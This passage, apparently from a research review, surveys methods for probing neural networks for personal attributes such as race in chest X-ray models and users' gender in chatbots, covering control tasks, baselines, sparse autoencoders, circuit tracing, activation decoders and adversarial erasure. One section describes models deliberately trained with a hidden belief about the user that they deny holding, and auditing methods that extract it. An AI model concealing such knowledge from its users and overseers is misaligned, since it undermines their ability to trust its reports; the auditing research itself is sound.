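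Even when a feature is visible, its cause can be unclear. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* strengthened or weakened particular features in generated X-rays, and experts described those that changed a network's prediction of race. More conspicuous bones and lower collarbones made the network more likely to predict that a patient was Black. Bones might stand out because they are denser or because of the exposure, and the apparent height of the collarbones depends partly on posture and the angle of the beam.

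The choice of patients can have a much larger effect. Duffy and colleagues built training sets of heart ultrasounds in which they varied how closely race was linked to sex. The sets ranged from one in which half the patients in each racial group were men to one in which every White patient was a man and every other patient was a woman. They did the same with age, and kept the size of the training set constant. Depending on the strength of these links, the AUC for predicting race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. The highest AUC matched that for predicting sex or age itself.

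The test patients must have had the same imbalance, because otherwise a network that only detected sex could not have predicted race. Linking race to sex or age in this way hardly changed how well networks predicted sex and age, and AUCs stayed between 0.80 and 0.84. Networks therefore seem to predict race from these videos largely through other characteristics. The same may not be true of chest X-rays, where Gichoya and colleagues predicted race far better from the images than from age, sex, disease and body build together.

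A trace reveals an attribute only if it differs enough between groups. *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* reports that a network could predict several scanner settings, age and sex from MRI scans, but not ethnic group, marital status or religion. In that hospital system, traces of the scanner settings were easy to detect but apparently didn't differ enough between groups to reveal the last three attributes.

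### Observations that separate the explanations

A single probe score is consistent with almost any of these explanations. To choose between them, researchers have to vary one factor at a time and check whether the score changes.

| Comparison | If the scores are the same | If the scores differ |
|---|---|---|
| A network before and after training | The network passes on what the input contains | Training made the attribute easier or harder to decode |
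| Training data with and without a link between attribute and target | The network doesn't need the link | Training rewarded the attribute as a hint |
| A task that includes the attribute and one that doesn't | General features or the input itself are enough | Being part of the target matters |
| Scans with varied settings and scans with identical settings | The signal probably comes from the patients | Data collection contributes to the signal |

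The single-race classifiers are close to the second comparison, and their nearly unchanged scores count against association as the reason they encode race. Testing at another hospital is a weaker substitute for the fourth comparison, because two hospitals may share the same habits. The scores for predicting race from heart ultrasound fell at a second hospital. Those from chest X-rays held up, but the X-ray signal could still come from a widely shared practice, such as taking more front-to-back images of some groups.

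## How can a learned representation be told apart from what a probe finds by itself?

A probe can score well even if the model has learned nothing about the attribute. Suppose a model only copied a photograph's pixels into its representation. A large neural network trained on those copies could still learn to tell old faces from young ones, and a researcher who used that network as a probe could report that the model encodes age. If all the photographs of old people were black and white, even a linear probe would succeed.

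In the first case the probe itself learns to predict the attribute, and in the second the input already reveals it. Researchers have controls for both problems, but most come from work on grammar, and some need adapting before they can be used for attributes of people.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and adverb, using 45 labels. They then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. If "dog" was given the label "adverb", for example, every occurrence of "dog" was labelled an adverb. These labels follow no rule that ELMo could have learned, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label.

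Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network is no better than the linear probe at the real task, but it can memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. It also often labelled singular names ending in *-s* as plural, a mistake the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network combined two separate features, a plural ending and being a name, into a category that ELMo doesn't represent.

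A weakness of control tasks is that a representation can contain information about the random labels, because a word's label depends on which word it is, and the representation encodes that. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives this explanation for a result from its own method, which gets the answer out of the model with a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74% accuracy on random labels, which would make it less selective than the ordinary probes it was compared with, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

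The control also requires the items given random labels to appear in both the training and the test data. Words do, but patients don't if researchers keep all of a patient's scans on one side of the split. A probe then can't predict a new patient's random label, however well it memorises, so the control score will always be at chance. Random labels are more useful for things that recur, such as first names, occupations or hospitals.

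Another version shuffles the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning in language models, shuffled labels among activations from the same position in the reasoning, because success depended partly on that position. The control probes could therefore learn only the differences between positions. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other. For X-rays, researchers could shuffle the race labels among patients of the same age and sex at the same hospital. A probe trained on the shuffled labels would show how much of the original probe's score comes from age, sex and hospital alone.

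### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how hard a probe has to work for its score. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the representations of *n* people, but only the sender has the labels. The sender has to transmit them in as few bits as possible. With *K* equally likely labels and no probe, this takes *n* log₂ *K* bits. If both sides have a probe that gives the correct label *y*ᵢ a probability *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ), the cost falls to

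−Σ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ).

But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so its cost has to be counted too. The "online" code does this by sending the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first *t*₁ labels without a probe, both sides train the same probe on them, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The total is

*t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks).

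For example, suppose half of 1,000 patients are women. Without a probe, encoding their sex labels takes 1,000 bits. With a probe, it might take 100 bits for the first 100 labels, half a bit each for the next 400 and 0.3 bits each for the last 500, for a total of 450 bits. With a different representation, the probe might find no pattern until it had 500 examples. The middle 400 labels would then take 400 bits and the total would be 650, even though the final probe was equally good.

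A second method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution and computes

KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)],

where α is the distribution of the weights that both sides agreed on beforehand, β is their distribution after training, KL measures how far β has moved from α, and E is an average over weights drawn from β. A complicated rule needs precise weights, which makes the first term large.

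The two codes gave similar results. In ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a neural-network probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). Yet the random labels took 302,000 bits to send with the online code, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the real labels had a shorter description length in all ten.

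Lauscher and colleagues used the online code in their study of what RoBERTa and similar models encode about writers' gender and age. The trends across models matched those in the ordinary probe scores, so they probably don't depend on how flexible the probe was. Scores varied greatly with the kind of text, and RoBERTa-large's F1 score for the writer's gender was 81% on Facebook posts by public figures but only 57% on posts by members of Congress. Description length can't show whether the public figures' posts were easier simply because their words made gender more obvious, since a signal that is plain in the text also takes few bits to transmit.

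### Untrained and unrelated networks

To find out whether training made an attribute easier to decode, researchers can run the same probe on a network with random weights. The untrained network can score almost as well as the trained one. Hewitt and Liang got 96.3% for parts of speech from an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word representations, against 96.6% from ELMo's second trained layer. The difference in selectivity was larger, at 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, so the probe on the trained layer was relying less on recognising individual words.

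Glocker and colleagues applied this control to chest X-rays, probing four frozen networks for race on CheXpert. The table gives the AUC for each racial group against everyone else.

| Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
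| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Averaged over the groups, the probe scores 0.08 higher on the main disease network than on a network with random weights, so training on images of some kind made race easier to decode. But it scores less than 0.01 higher than on the ImageNet network, so learning to diagnose X-rays helped the probe hardly more than learning to recognise animals and household objects. The probe scored about the same on the network trained only on White patients, although race didn't vary in that network's training data. The results were similar on MIMIC-CXR, another large collection of chest X-rays, and with a different network design.

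Glocker's team also trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. Its average AUC was about 0.17 higher than the linear probe's for race and about 0.07 higher for sex. The X-rays therefore contain much more information about race than the probe recovered from the disease network.

The joint network detected disease about as well as the original one. This could mean that race and sex don't help with diagnosis, or that the original network already used them, so providing the labels added nothing. Glocker and colleagues reply that in the second case the original network should have encoded race almost as strongly as the joint one, which it didn't. This makes heavy reliance on race less likely, but a network could still rely slightly on a weakly encoded attribute.

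### Necessary but not sufficient

Glocker and colleagues describe three scenarios based on their example of coloured crosses and circles. In each, a network has learned to sort the shapes by colour, and someone probes it for shape.

- **Scenario A.** Colour depends on one feature and shape on another. The network needs only the colour feature, so a probe for shape fails.
- **Scenario B.** Colour and shape depend on the same two features in different ways. For instance, a figure might be blue if the features add up to more than zero, and a cross if the first is larger than the second. A probe for shape succeeds perfectly, but shape has no effect on the network's answer.
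- **Scenario C.** Nearly all the crosses are blue and nearly all the circles orange. Anything that separates the colours also separates the shapes, and the network may be using either.

A failed probe suggests that the model doesn't use the attribute, but a successful one, however high its score, can't show whether the model uses the attribute or merely has features that contain information about it. Glocker and colleagues therefore call a positive result necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model uses an attribute. They compare the probe to a medical test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

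When a linear probe can't find an attribute, it is safest to conclude that the model doesn't use it if the probe was applied to the last layer. The prediction layer computes a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so a linear probe can use them in the same way as the model does. In earlier layers, an attribute may be in a form that later computations can use but a linear probe misses, as the study of object counting found.

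To tell scenario B from scenario C, Glocker's team looked at the directions in which the activations varied most. In the disease network, the main direction separated sick patients from healthy ones. Plots showed no obvious pattern by race or sex, although younger patients clustered with those who had no disease. In the joint network, the first direction mainly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. These directions are at right angles, which suggests scenario B. But the joint network had been trained on race labels, so the disease network might be arranged differently, and a probe can easily detect attributes that such plots don't show.

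Statistical tests, however, showed that the disease network's scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) were distributed differently for Black patients than for White or Asian patients, even after the team resampled the test set to balance age and disease rates across the groups. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network uses race but don't rule it out. One possible cause of the difference in scores is that doctors misdiagnosed some groups more often, which would put errors in the disease labels that resampling can't correct.

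### Floors, ceilings and headroom

An untrained network still processes the input, so a more direct floor is how well a simple program, without a neural network, can predict the attribute from the input itself. *How High Is 0.6?*, published in October 2026, combines this floor with a ceiling.

Let *T* be the quantity the probe predicts, *I* the full input and *O* a restricted description of that input, such as a count of its words. The definitions use *R*², the share of the variation in *T* that a set of predictions explains. *R*² is 0 when every prediction is the average of *T* and 1 when every prediction is correct.

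- The floor is the best *R*² that anyone could reach from *O*: 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*).
- The ceiling is the best *R*² that anyone could reach from *I*: 1 − E[Var(*T* | *I*)] / Var(*T*).
- The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor.

Var(*T* | *O*) is the variation in *T* that remains once *O* is known, and E averages it over cases. A probe with a score of *R*² recovers a share of the headroom equal to

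(*R*² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A score of 0.6 recovers half the headroom if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling 0.7, and none of it if the floor is also 0.6. In the paper's tests on a model of gene activity, probes scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probes recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

Researchers estimate the floor by training simple classifiers on *O*. When *O* is the count of each word in a text, it may contain everything needed to work out the answer. The estimated floor then measures what a simple classifier can learn from those counts with the probe's training data, and the headroom is what a model could add through knowledge of the world or further computation.

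There is little headroom between the floor and the ceiling when the input practically states the attribute, as in role-played conversations, because the floor is then almost as high as the ceiling. Headroom also disappears in many real conversations, where the input barely reveals the attribute and the ceiling drops. A poor probe score on real conversations is therefore weak evidence that a model fails to represent its users.

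### Word counts and the user model

*How High Is 0.6?* applies this floor to the probes that Chen and colleagues trained on Llama-2-Chat, whose accuracies ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. It counts the words, pairs of words and strings of two to four characters in the same role-played conversations, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and trains a linear classifier on the weighted counts without using a language model.

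| Attribute | Whole conversation | User's messages only | Trained on GPT-3.5's conversations, tested on Llama's | Naming the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.98 | not available | 0.33 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

The reading probes, which used activations from an added prompt about the user, all score within the floor's margin of error. The control probes, which used activations from the user's own message, all score one to four points below it. The users' messages alone are enough to reach the floor, so the clues are in what the role-played users wrote, not in the chatbot's replies.

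The fourth column shows whether the clues depend on which model wrote the conversations. The paper concludes that they partly do, because the scores fall. This seems right for age and socioeconomic status, where a classifier trained and tested on Llama's conversations scored 0.93 and 0.97. But for gender, such a classifier scored only 0.77, almost the same as the one trained on GPT-3.5's conversations, so Llama's imitations of men and women were apparently just harder to tell apart.

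*How High Is 0.6?* states that the accuracies can neither establish nor rule out a user model in Llama-2-Chat, because the conversations were written to reveal the attribute. A probe on a chatbot with a perfect model of its user would also get about 0.98. To find out whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model, researchers would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute, or other evidence, such as steering.

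Even a probe that scores below the floor may have found something new, because a representation can discard some of the wording while adding an inference that word counts don't capture. Conditional probing tests for this by training one classifier on the word counts and another on the word counts together with the activations, then comparing their scores. *How High Is 0.6?* reports this comparison for other models but not for users' attributes.

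Other recent studies use several baselines. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes language models for information about authorship, compares its probes with counts of words, counts of character strings, 14 simple statistics such as sentence length, and the average of the text's input embeddings. The embeddings are useful because they contain associations, such as the one between "nurse" and women, before the model processes the sentence.

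Probes can beat such baselines. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed language models for the capabilities that a request calls for and included 220 requests whose wording pointed to the wrong answer. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points on these requests. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's decoys, such as "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", also use misleading wording, although a count of word pairs could still pick out "I'm poor".

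### Testing the probe on other data

Testing a probe on data from another source makes it harder for the probe to succeed through wording or other accidental features of the first dataset. *How High Is 0.6?* gives an example from research on whether language models represent truth. A classifier trained only on word counts identified true statements about which of two numbers is larger with 97% to 99% accuracy. When it was tested on translations from Spanish, its accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing. Probes trained on Llama-2's activations for the number statements scored 97% on the translations.

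Testing a probe on data from a different source also helps show what it has picked up. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) trained probes for race on indirect mentions in clinical text, such as a patient's language or country. The direction for "White" was close to words about Russia and Eastern Europe, because Russian was the most common language recorded for White patients in that dataset. Such a probe could do well on new patients from the same source but badly on patients from almost anywhere else.

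Clues to a person's race can also be correlated with other features of the text. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that the type of clue explained 45% of the variation in the reading level of prompts. African-American English lowered the measured level, and earlier dialogue raised it. A probe trained on only one type of clue might partly detect how complex the text is.

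### Linear and non-linear probes

Krug and Stober argue that linear probes are not enough, because people who build on a pre-trained network usually add non-linear layers that could use information a linear probe can't. Their own linear probes did poorly on new faces, which they take to mean that the networks encode the attributes in a form that doesn't generalise. But with so few images per group, the probes might have fitted random labels equally well. Repeating the training with shuffled labels would test this.

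A non-linear probe has the opposite problem, since the probe itself may compute the attribute. In Sourget and colleagues' study, only the neural-network probe clearly detected race in the X-ray model Biovil. Its success on new patients showed that the information was in the embedding, but not how much computation the probe had done to extract it. Comparing description lengths for the trained model and an untrained copy would help.

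A linear probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels. *How High Is 0.6?* re-examines a model trained on the board game Othello, in which discs change colour during play. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty had an accuracy of 0.74, below the 0.80 of a baseline that ignored the colour changes. A linear probe scored 0.99 when the labels were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Probes for personal attributes may have the same problem. For example, a model could represent whether a user is a child or an adult, which a probe for four equal age bands would partly miss.

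### Errors in the labels

Random errors in the labels lower the ceiling. Suppose an attribute has two equally common values and a share *e* of the test labels is wrong at random. A probe whose true AUC is *A* will then appear to have an AUC of

0.5 + (1 − 2*e*)(*A* − 0.5).

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect probe scores 0.90 and its lead over a floor shrinks by a fifth, so a real difference can fall within the margin of error. Systematic errors can raise the score, and the best way to notice them is to compute a floor with the same labels. For example, if a tool guessed the labels from people's names, a simple count of the letters in those names should predict the labels very well.

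### What a convincing study reports

Few studies of demographic attributes combine many of these controls. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, comes closer than most. He gave the language model Mistral-7B prompts naming a group, such as Asian Hindus, and checked whether groups that answer surveys differently are also further apart in the model's activations. He searched 1,024 attention heads, the parts of the model that combine information from different tokens. Searching that many heads produces high correlations by chance, and the best head still reached roughly 0.34 to 0.46 when the group labels were shuffled. After correcting for this, he found correlations of up to 0.63.

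The similarity of the group names alone gave correlations of 0.21 to 0.64. After this effect was removed, one head still matched the survey in five of six kinds of group, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.59, but the result for race combined with religion was not statistically significant. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error, so the model barely used the differences between groups that it represented.

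Belinkov's advice, as *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) summarises it, is to report baselines, control tasks and upper bounds. For attributes of people, a convincing study would report:

1. scores on people who played no part in training the probe or in choosing the layer;
2. a floor from the raw input, with the same people and labels;
3. the same probe on an untrained network and on one trained for an unrelated task;
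4. a control task or description length, especially if the probe is non-linear;
5. a ceiling, including an estimate of how many labels are wrong;
6. a test on data from another source, where the obvious clues differ;
7. an experiment that changes the attribute in the representation, if the claim is that the model uses it.

None of the major findings about sensitive attributes meets every requirement on the list. The table compares them with the closest available thing to a baseline.

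| Finding | Nearest floor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Race in an X-ray disease network | Random weights; ImageNet network | 0.08 above random weights, level with ImageNet |
| Attributes of role-played users in Llama-2-Chat | Word and character counts | No better than the floor |
| Sexual orientation in VGG-Face | 75 colour values | 0.05 above the floor |
| Race in a gender classifier | Guessing | Well above guessing, but no floor from the image |
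| Authors' gender and age in RoBERTa | Versions with less training text | Rises with more text |

The X-ray result is the best controlled, but it supports a narrower claim than people often draw from it. Race can be decoded from networks trained to diagnose disease, and training on images makes it easier to decode, but nothing suggests that learning to diagnose is the cause. Askari and Golnari's results for DINOv2, which was trained on general images, support the same interpretation.

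For language models, the RoBERTa result is the strongest evidence that training makes attributes of real authors easier to decode, although the version trained on the least text was also a smaller network. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's user probes pass a demanding transfer test. A word-count classifier trained on messages such as "I'm a woman" could infer little when a user mentions only being a nurse. But the input embedding of "nurse" might be enough to infer gender, and a probe on those embeddings would show whether the rest of the model adds information about the user.

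## Can such representations be found without choosing the attribute in advance?

A probe can only find an attribute that a researcher has thought of and has labels for. Researchers probed X-ray models for race because hospitals record it. If the same models also encoded whether a patient grew up at high altitude, probes for age, sex and race would not reveal it.

Other methods break a model's activations into parts or translate them into words, and researchers work out what these represent only afterwards. But most studies of personal attributes still specify the attribute at some stage, through labels, multiple-choice options or the wording of a question. They show that a method can detect a chosen attribute, which is easier than discovering one nobody was looking for. Researchers also need to test anything an open search finds, using labels and the usual controls for probes.

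### Looking at single neurons

The simplest approach is to examine a network's neurons, the units that each compute one activation. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues did this for CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with their captions. They collected the images that activated a neuron most and generated others by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise its activation. They then looked at both sets of images and named the neuron.

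Some neurons responded to a particular person or character. One responded to Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Others responded to a region of the world, including its place names, buildings, clothing and the faces of people who live there, so they carried information about ethnicity. A third group responded to traits such as age, gender and moustaches.

Nobody chose these attributes in advance, so this was an open search. However, captions often mention a person's age, sex or nationality, so CLIP's training directly favoured learning them. Without a complete list of what CLIP encodes, nobody could calculate how much the search missed, but it would tend to miss attributes spread over many neurons.

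### Splitting activations into features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to solve that problem. An SAE is a small network that turns a representation *x* into a much longer list of numbers,

*f* = *g*(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*),

where *W* is a table of weights, *b* and *c* are constants, and *g* usually replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the SAE so that it can rebuild *x* from *f* while keeping most of *f* at zero. Each entry in *f* is called a feature. Since only a few features are active at a time, many of them correspond to something a person can name. Training requires no labels, only the model's activations on a lot of text. A person or a language model then describes each feature from the passages that activate it most.

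This leaves far too many features to read. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, rank them by

average activation in the prompt × log(1 / share of all text in which the feature is active).

Suppose one feature has an average activation of 4 and is active on half of all tokens. With natural logarithms, it scores 4 × 0.69 = 2.8. A feature with an average activation of 1 that is active on one token in a thousand scores 1 × 6.9 = 6.9. The formula gives high scores to features that are active on this prompt but rarely active overall, whatever they represent.

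SAEs can miss attributes too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an SAE only approximates the original activations and leaves an error that nobody can interpret. If an attribute is encoded in that error, no feature will show it.

### Models with a planted belief about the user

To measure whether a method finds the right attribute, researchers need a model whose assumptions they know. Cywiński's team trained copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open chatbot from Google, some to treat every user as a woman and others to treat every user as a man. They used 500 questions on subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that suited only one gender, and added examples in which the model denies knowing the user's gender. The training text never stated the gender.

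The team also mixed in ten times as much unrelated text, because training on a narrow set of examples can leave traces in a model's activations whatever the user asks. In an earlier draft, they had left out this text, which made methods that examine activations look unrealistically good.

A smaller model, acting as an auditor, then guessed the user's gender from one exchange with the trained model, along with either descriptions of the highest-ranked SAE features or the words most similar to them. Its guesses were more accurate than when it saw only the exchange. Descriptions and words from the original Gemma didn't help, so the useful features must have come from the planted belief.

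SAEs worked less well when the auditor asked the model outright for the user's gender. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the model can refuse to answer without using the gender internally, leaving nothing for the SAE to detect. A much simpler method worked over 90% of the time. The researchers wrote the beginning of a reply that gave the secret away and let the model finish it.

The auditor knew that the secret was the user's gender and had only two answers to choose from. Otherwise, it would have had to identify gender as the relevant attribute from as many as 200 feature descriptions. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which compares SAEs with other methods, makes its gender test even less open-ended by keeping only features that contain gender-specific information.

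*Did you lie?* (2026) describes similar models, built from the newer Qwen 3.6 27B to test lie detectors. The tests also include questions about attributes for which the models have no planted belief, such as the user's age and hair colour. Searches for hidden attributes could use the same control, because if a method confidently reports a hair colour in these models, the result is probably spurious.

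### Tracing a circuit

Circuit tracing starts from a model's answer and works backwards to the neurons that produced it. Arora and colleagues do this in Llama 3.1 8B by estimating each neuron's contribution as

its activation × the change in the answer's score per unit of activation.

The answer's score is the sum of the model's scores for the five most likely next tokens. The researchers treat the network's non-linear steps as fixed when they calculate the rate of change. They keep the neurons that contribute at least 0.5% of the score and calculate how strongly these affect one another. The result is a circuit, which they interpret using automatically generated descriptions of the neurons.

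For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", researchers found 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. Two of the 23 represented Texas. When the researchers suppressed those two, the model named the capitals of other states.

The same paper traces how Llama infers a user's gender from the hobbies they mention. The researchers specified the attribute in advance, using labelled examples to pick out the neurons of interest. For each neuron, they calculated an AUC for how well its contribution separated examples with the label from the rest. The method could in principle support an open search, because the circuit should include any neuron that affects the answer, whatever it represents. The set-up is also artificial, since the prompts follow a template and the model's reply already begins with "Answer:". Real conversations contain many cues and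 seldom lead to an answer that depends on gender alone.

Without labels, reading the neuron descriptions might not have been enough to find the representation. In a test on addition, one neuron separated sums ending in 7 from all others with an AUC of 0.99, but its automatically generated description mentions years and US presidents. A neuron that encodes an unexpected attribute of the user could be just as easy to overlook.

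Newer work automates more of the process. *ADAG* (2026) presents software that groups the neurons in a circuit and describes each group. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model do the grouping. On questions like the one about Dallas, it found the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 cases. They then ran it on 1,000 circuits from Wikipedia text and had another model flag the interesting ones for a person to review. Nobody chose in advance what to look for, although this was only a proof of concept. Wikipedia articles have no user whose attributes a model could infer, but the same process could be run on real conversations.

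### Decoders that answer questions

Another approach is to train a language model, called a decoder, to answer questions about activations. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce built a decoder for Llama 3.1 8B.

1. They generated short descriptions of users covering 80 attributes, such as how often someone exercises, and questions whose answers should depend on them.
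2. They kept the 78,964 combinations in which Llama's reply fitted the description.
3. They took Llama's activations from the user's question, leaving out those from the description, and inserted them into a copy of Llama.
4. They trained the copy to answer questions such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

The decoder is meant to recover what Llama has inferred about the user, even if the inference is wrong. The researchers therefore compared the decoder's answers with Llama's "revealed belief", the attribute implied by its behaviour. They prompted Llama to write an imaginary Wikipedia infobox and obituary for the user in real conversations from PRISM, and kept only the conversations in which both texts implied the same gender.

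On these, the decoder matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama directly. That is only modestly better than chance, since PRISM has about as many men as women. The decoder matched Llama's revealed belief more often, 73% of the time, which suggests that it recovers some of the model's assumptions. It also predicted this belief better than a linear probe did, but the probe was trained to predict users' actual gender and used activations from only five tokens.

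With Llama 3.1 70B, the decoder was right about gender only 47% of the time. Asking the model directly was even less accurate, at 26% or 6% depending on the form of the question.

To test whether the decoder could handle new attributes, Choi and colleagues trained a version without six of the 80, including gender, age and religion. On most tests, this version did about as well as asking Llama an open question about the attribute, or better. A researcher therefore doesn't need training examples for every attribute, but still has to think of the attribute to ask about it. The decoder also chose its answers from a list of values in these tests. When steering Llama, the team used a more open question, like what the assistant mainly assumes about the user, but didn't report how accurately the decoder answers it.

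Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider mix of about a million examples and tested one on the Gemma models with a planted belief. It named the right gender 97% of the time, and 99.5% when given activations from only the last ten tokens. The question again offered only "Male" and "Female" as answers, and the training data included 48,000 examples of gender classification. A decoder trained without them reached 91% with the best training settings but only 65% with the next best.

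Scores were much lower when there were more possible answers. The researchers trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, such as their country of origin and favourite food, then asked the decoders about these facts. For the three open models, the decoders answered correctly about 14% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their decoders often give wrong answers without any indication of uncertainty. This is a particular problem in an open search, where there may be no label to check a surprising answer against.

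In a more open test in the same study, the researchers gave a decoder the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training, and asked only "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" Another model used the replies to guess what the training had been about. Its guesses scored an average of 2 out of 5, which meant it typically identified the subject, such as finance, but not that the training had taught the model to give bad advice. The test didn't involve user attributes.

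More training doesn't necessarily make a decoder more reliable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training a decoder on models that hide a secret word can leave it unable to detect particular concepts. If one of those concepts were an unexpected attribute, nobody would know to test whether the decoder could detect it.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) use one network to compress a model's activations into a short list of concepts and a second to answer questions using only that list. A researcher could read the list before deciding which attribute to ask about.

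### Belief self-distillation

The labels that Holmov and colleagues used for real conversations, each model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, are also the basis of their method, belief self-distillation. They compress the model's representation of a conversation, *h*, from 4,096 numbers to 128:

*v* = *Ah*.

A second copy of the model receives the same questions without the conversation. The researchers add *Bv* to its activations and adjust the tables *A* and *B* until its answers match those of the first copy. The 128 numbers are the second copy's only information about the user, so they have to contain whatever it needs to match those answers.

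Probes on these 128 numbers predicted the models' answers almost as well as probes on the full representation, with macro F1 scores within 4 points of each other in all three models tested. Changing the 128 numbers also changed the models' answers about the user more reliably than changing the full representation directly.

The method needs no labels from people, but Holmov's team chose the 13 attributes and their possible values beforehand, so it isn't an open search. Training doesn't require the 128 numbers to preserve anything else. The method also depends on the model's answers revealing its assumptions, so it might fail on a model like Cywiński's, which uses the user's gender but denies knowing it.

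## How is an attribute removed from a representation, and how much remains?

People erase an attribute from a representation to protect privacy, to make decisions fairer, or to find out whether a model relies on the attribute. In each case they need to know how much of it remains. They usually check by training new probes on the altered representation, and the result depends heavily on which probes they try.

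### Training against an adversary

One early method builds erasure into training. An encoder *E* turns the input into a representation *z*, a classifier *C* predicts the task label *y* from *z*, and a third network, the adversary *D*, predicts the sensitive attribute *s* from *z*. As Song and Shmatikov write it, the objective is

min over *E* and *C*, max over *D*, of the average of [γ log *p*(*s* | *z*) − log *p*(*y* | *z*)].

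Training *D* raises the probability it assigns to the true attribute. Training *E* and *C* lowers the whole expression by making the attribute harder for *D* to predict and the task label easier for *C* to predict. The constant γ sets the weight given to hiding the attribute.

An attribute can remain in a representation even when the adversary does no better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this with networks that predicted either a tweet's sentiment or whether it had mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that neither label was associated with the author's race, gender or age. The race labels were proxies based largely on dialect. After 50 passes through the sentiment data, the adversary identified race with 49.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and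 trained a new classifier with the same design on the same tweets. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets that the adversarial training had not used.

| Task | Attribute | New classifier, ordinary training | New classifier, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

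The adversaries themselves scored between 49% and 54%. The difference probably arises because training changes the encoder to spoil any pattern an adversary comes to rely on, whereas a new classifier can learn from a fixed representation. Larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once all helped, but none removed the attribute completely. At the heaviest weights, the networks stopped learning the main task.

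Song and Shmatikov, who call this kind of erasure "censoring", also found a way to partly reverse it. They first train a separate network to predict the attribute from the original inputs. They then train a transformation *T* that maps each censored representation *z* approximately to that network's representation *z*′ of the same input, by minimising ‖*T*(*z*) − *z*′‖². Finally, they train a probe on *T*(*z*).

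| What the model predicts | Attribute | Guessing | Uncensored | Censored | De-censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face | Race | 42.52% | 62.18% | 53.28% | 59.38% |
| Indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 1.37% | 31.03% | 12.56% | 19.71% |
| Review score | Author | 15.88% | 33.09% | 27.32% | 31.36% |

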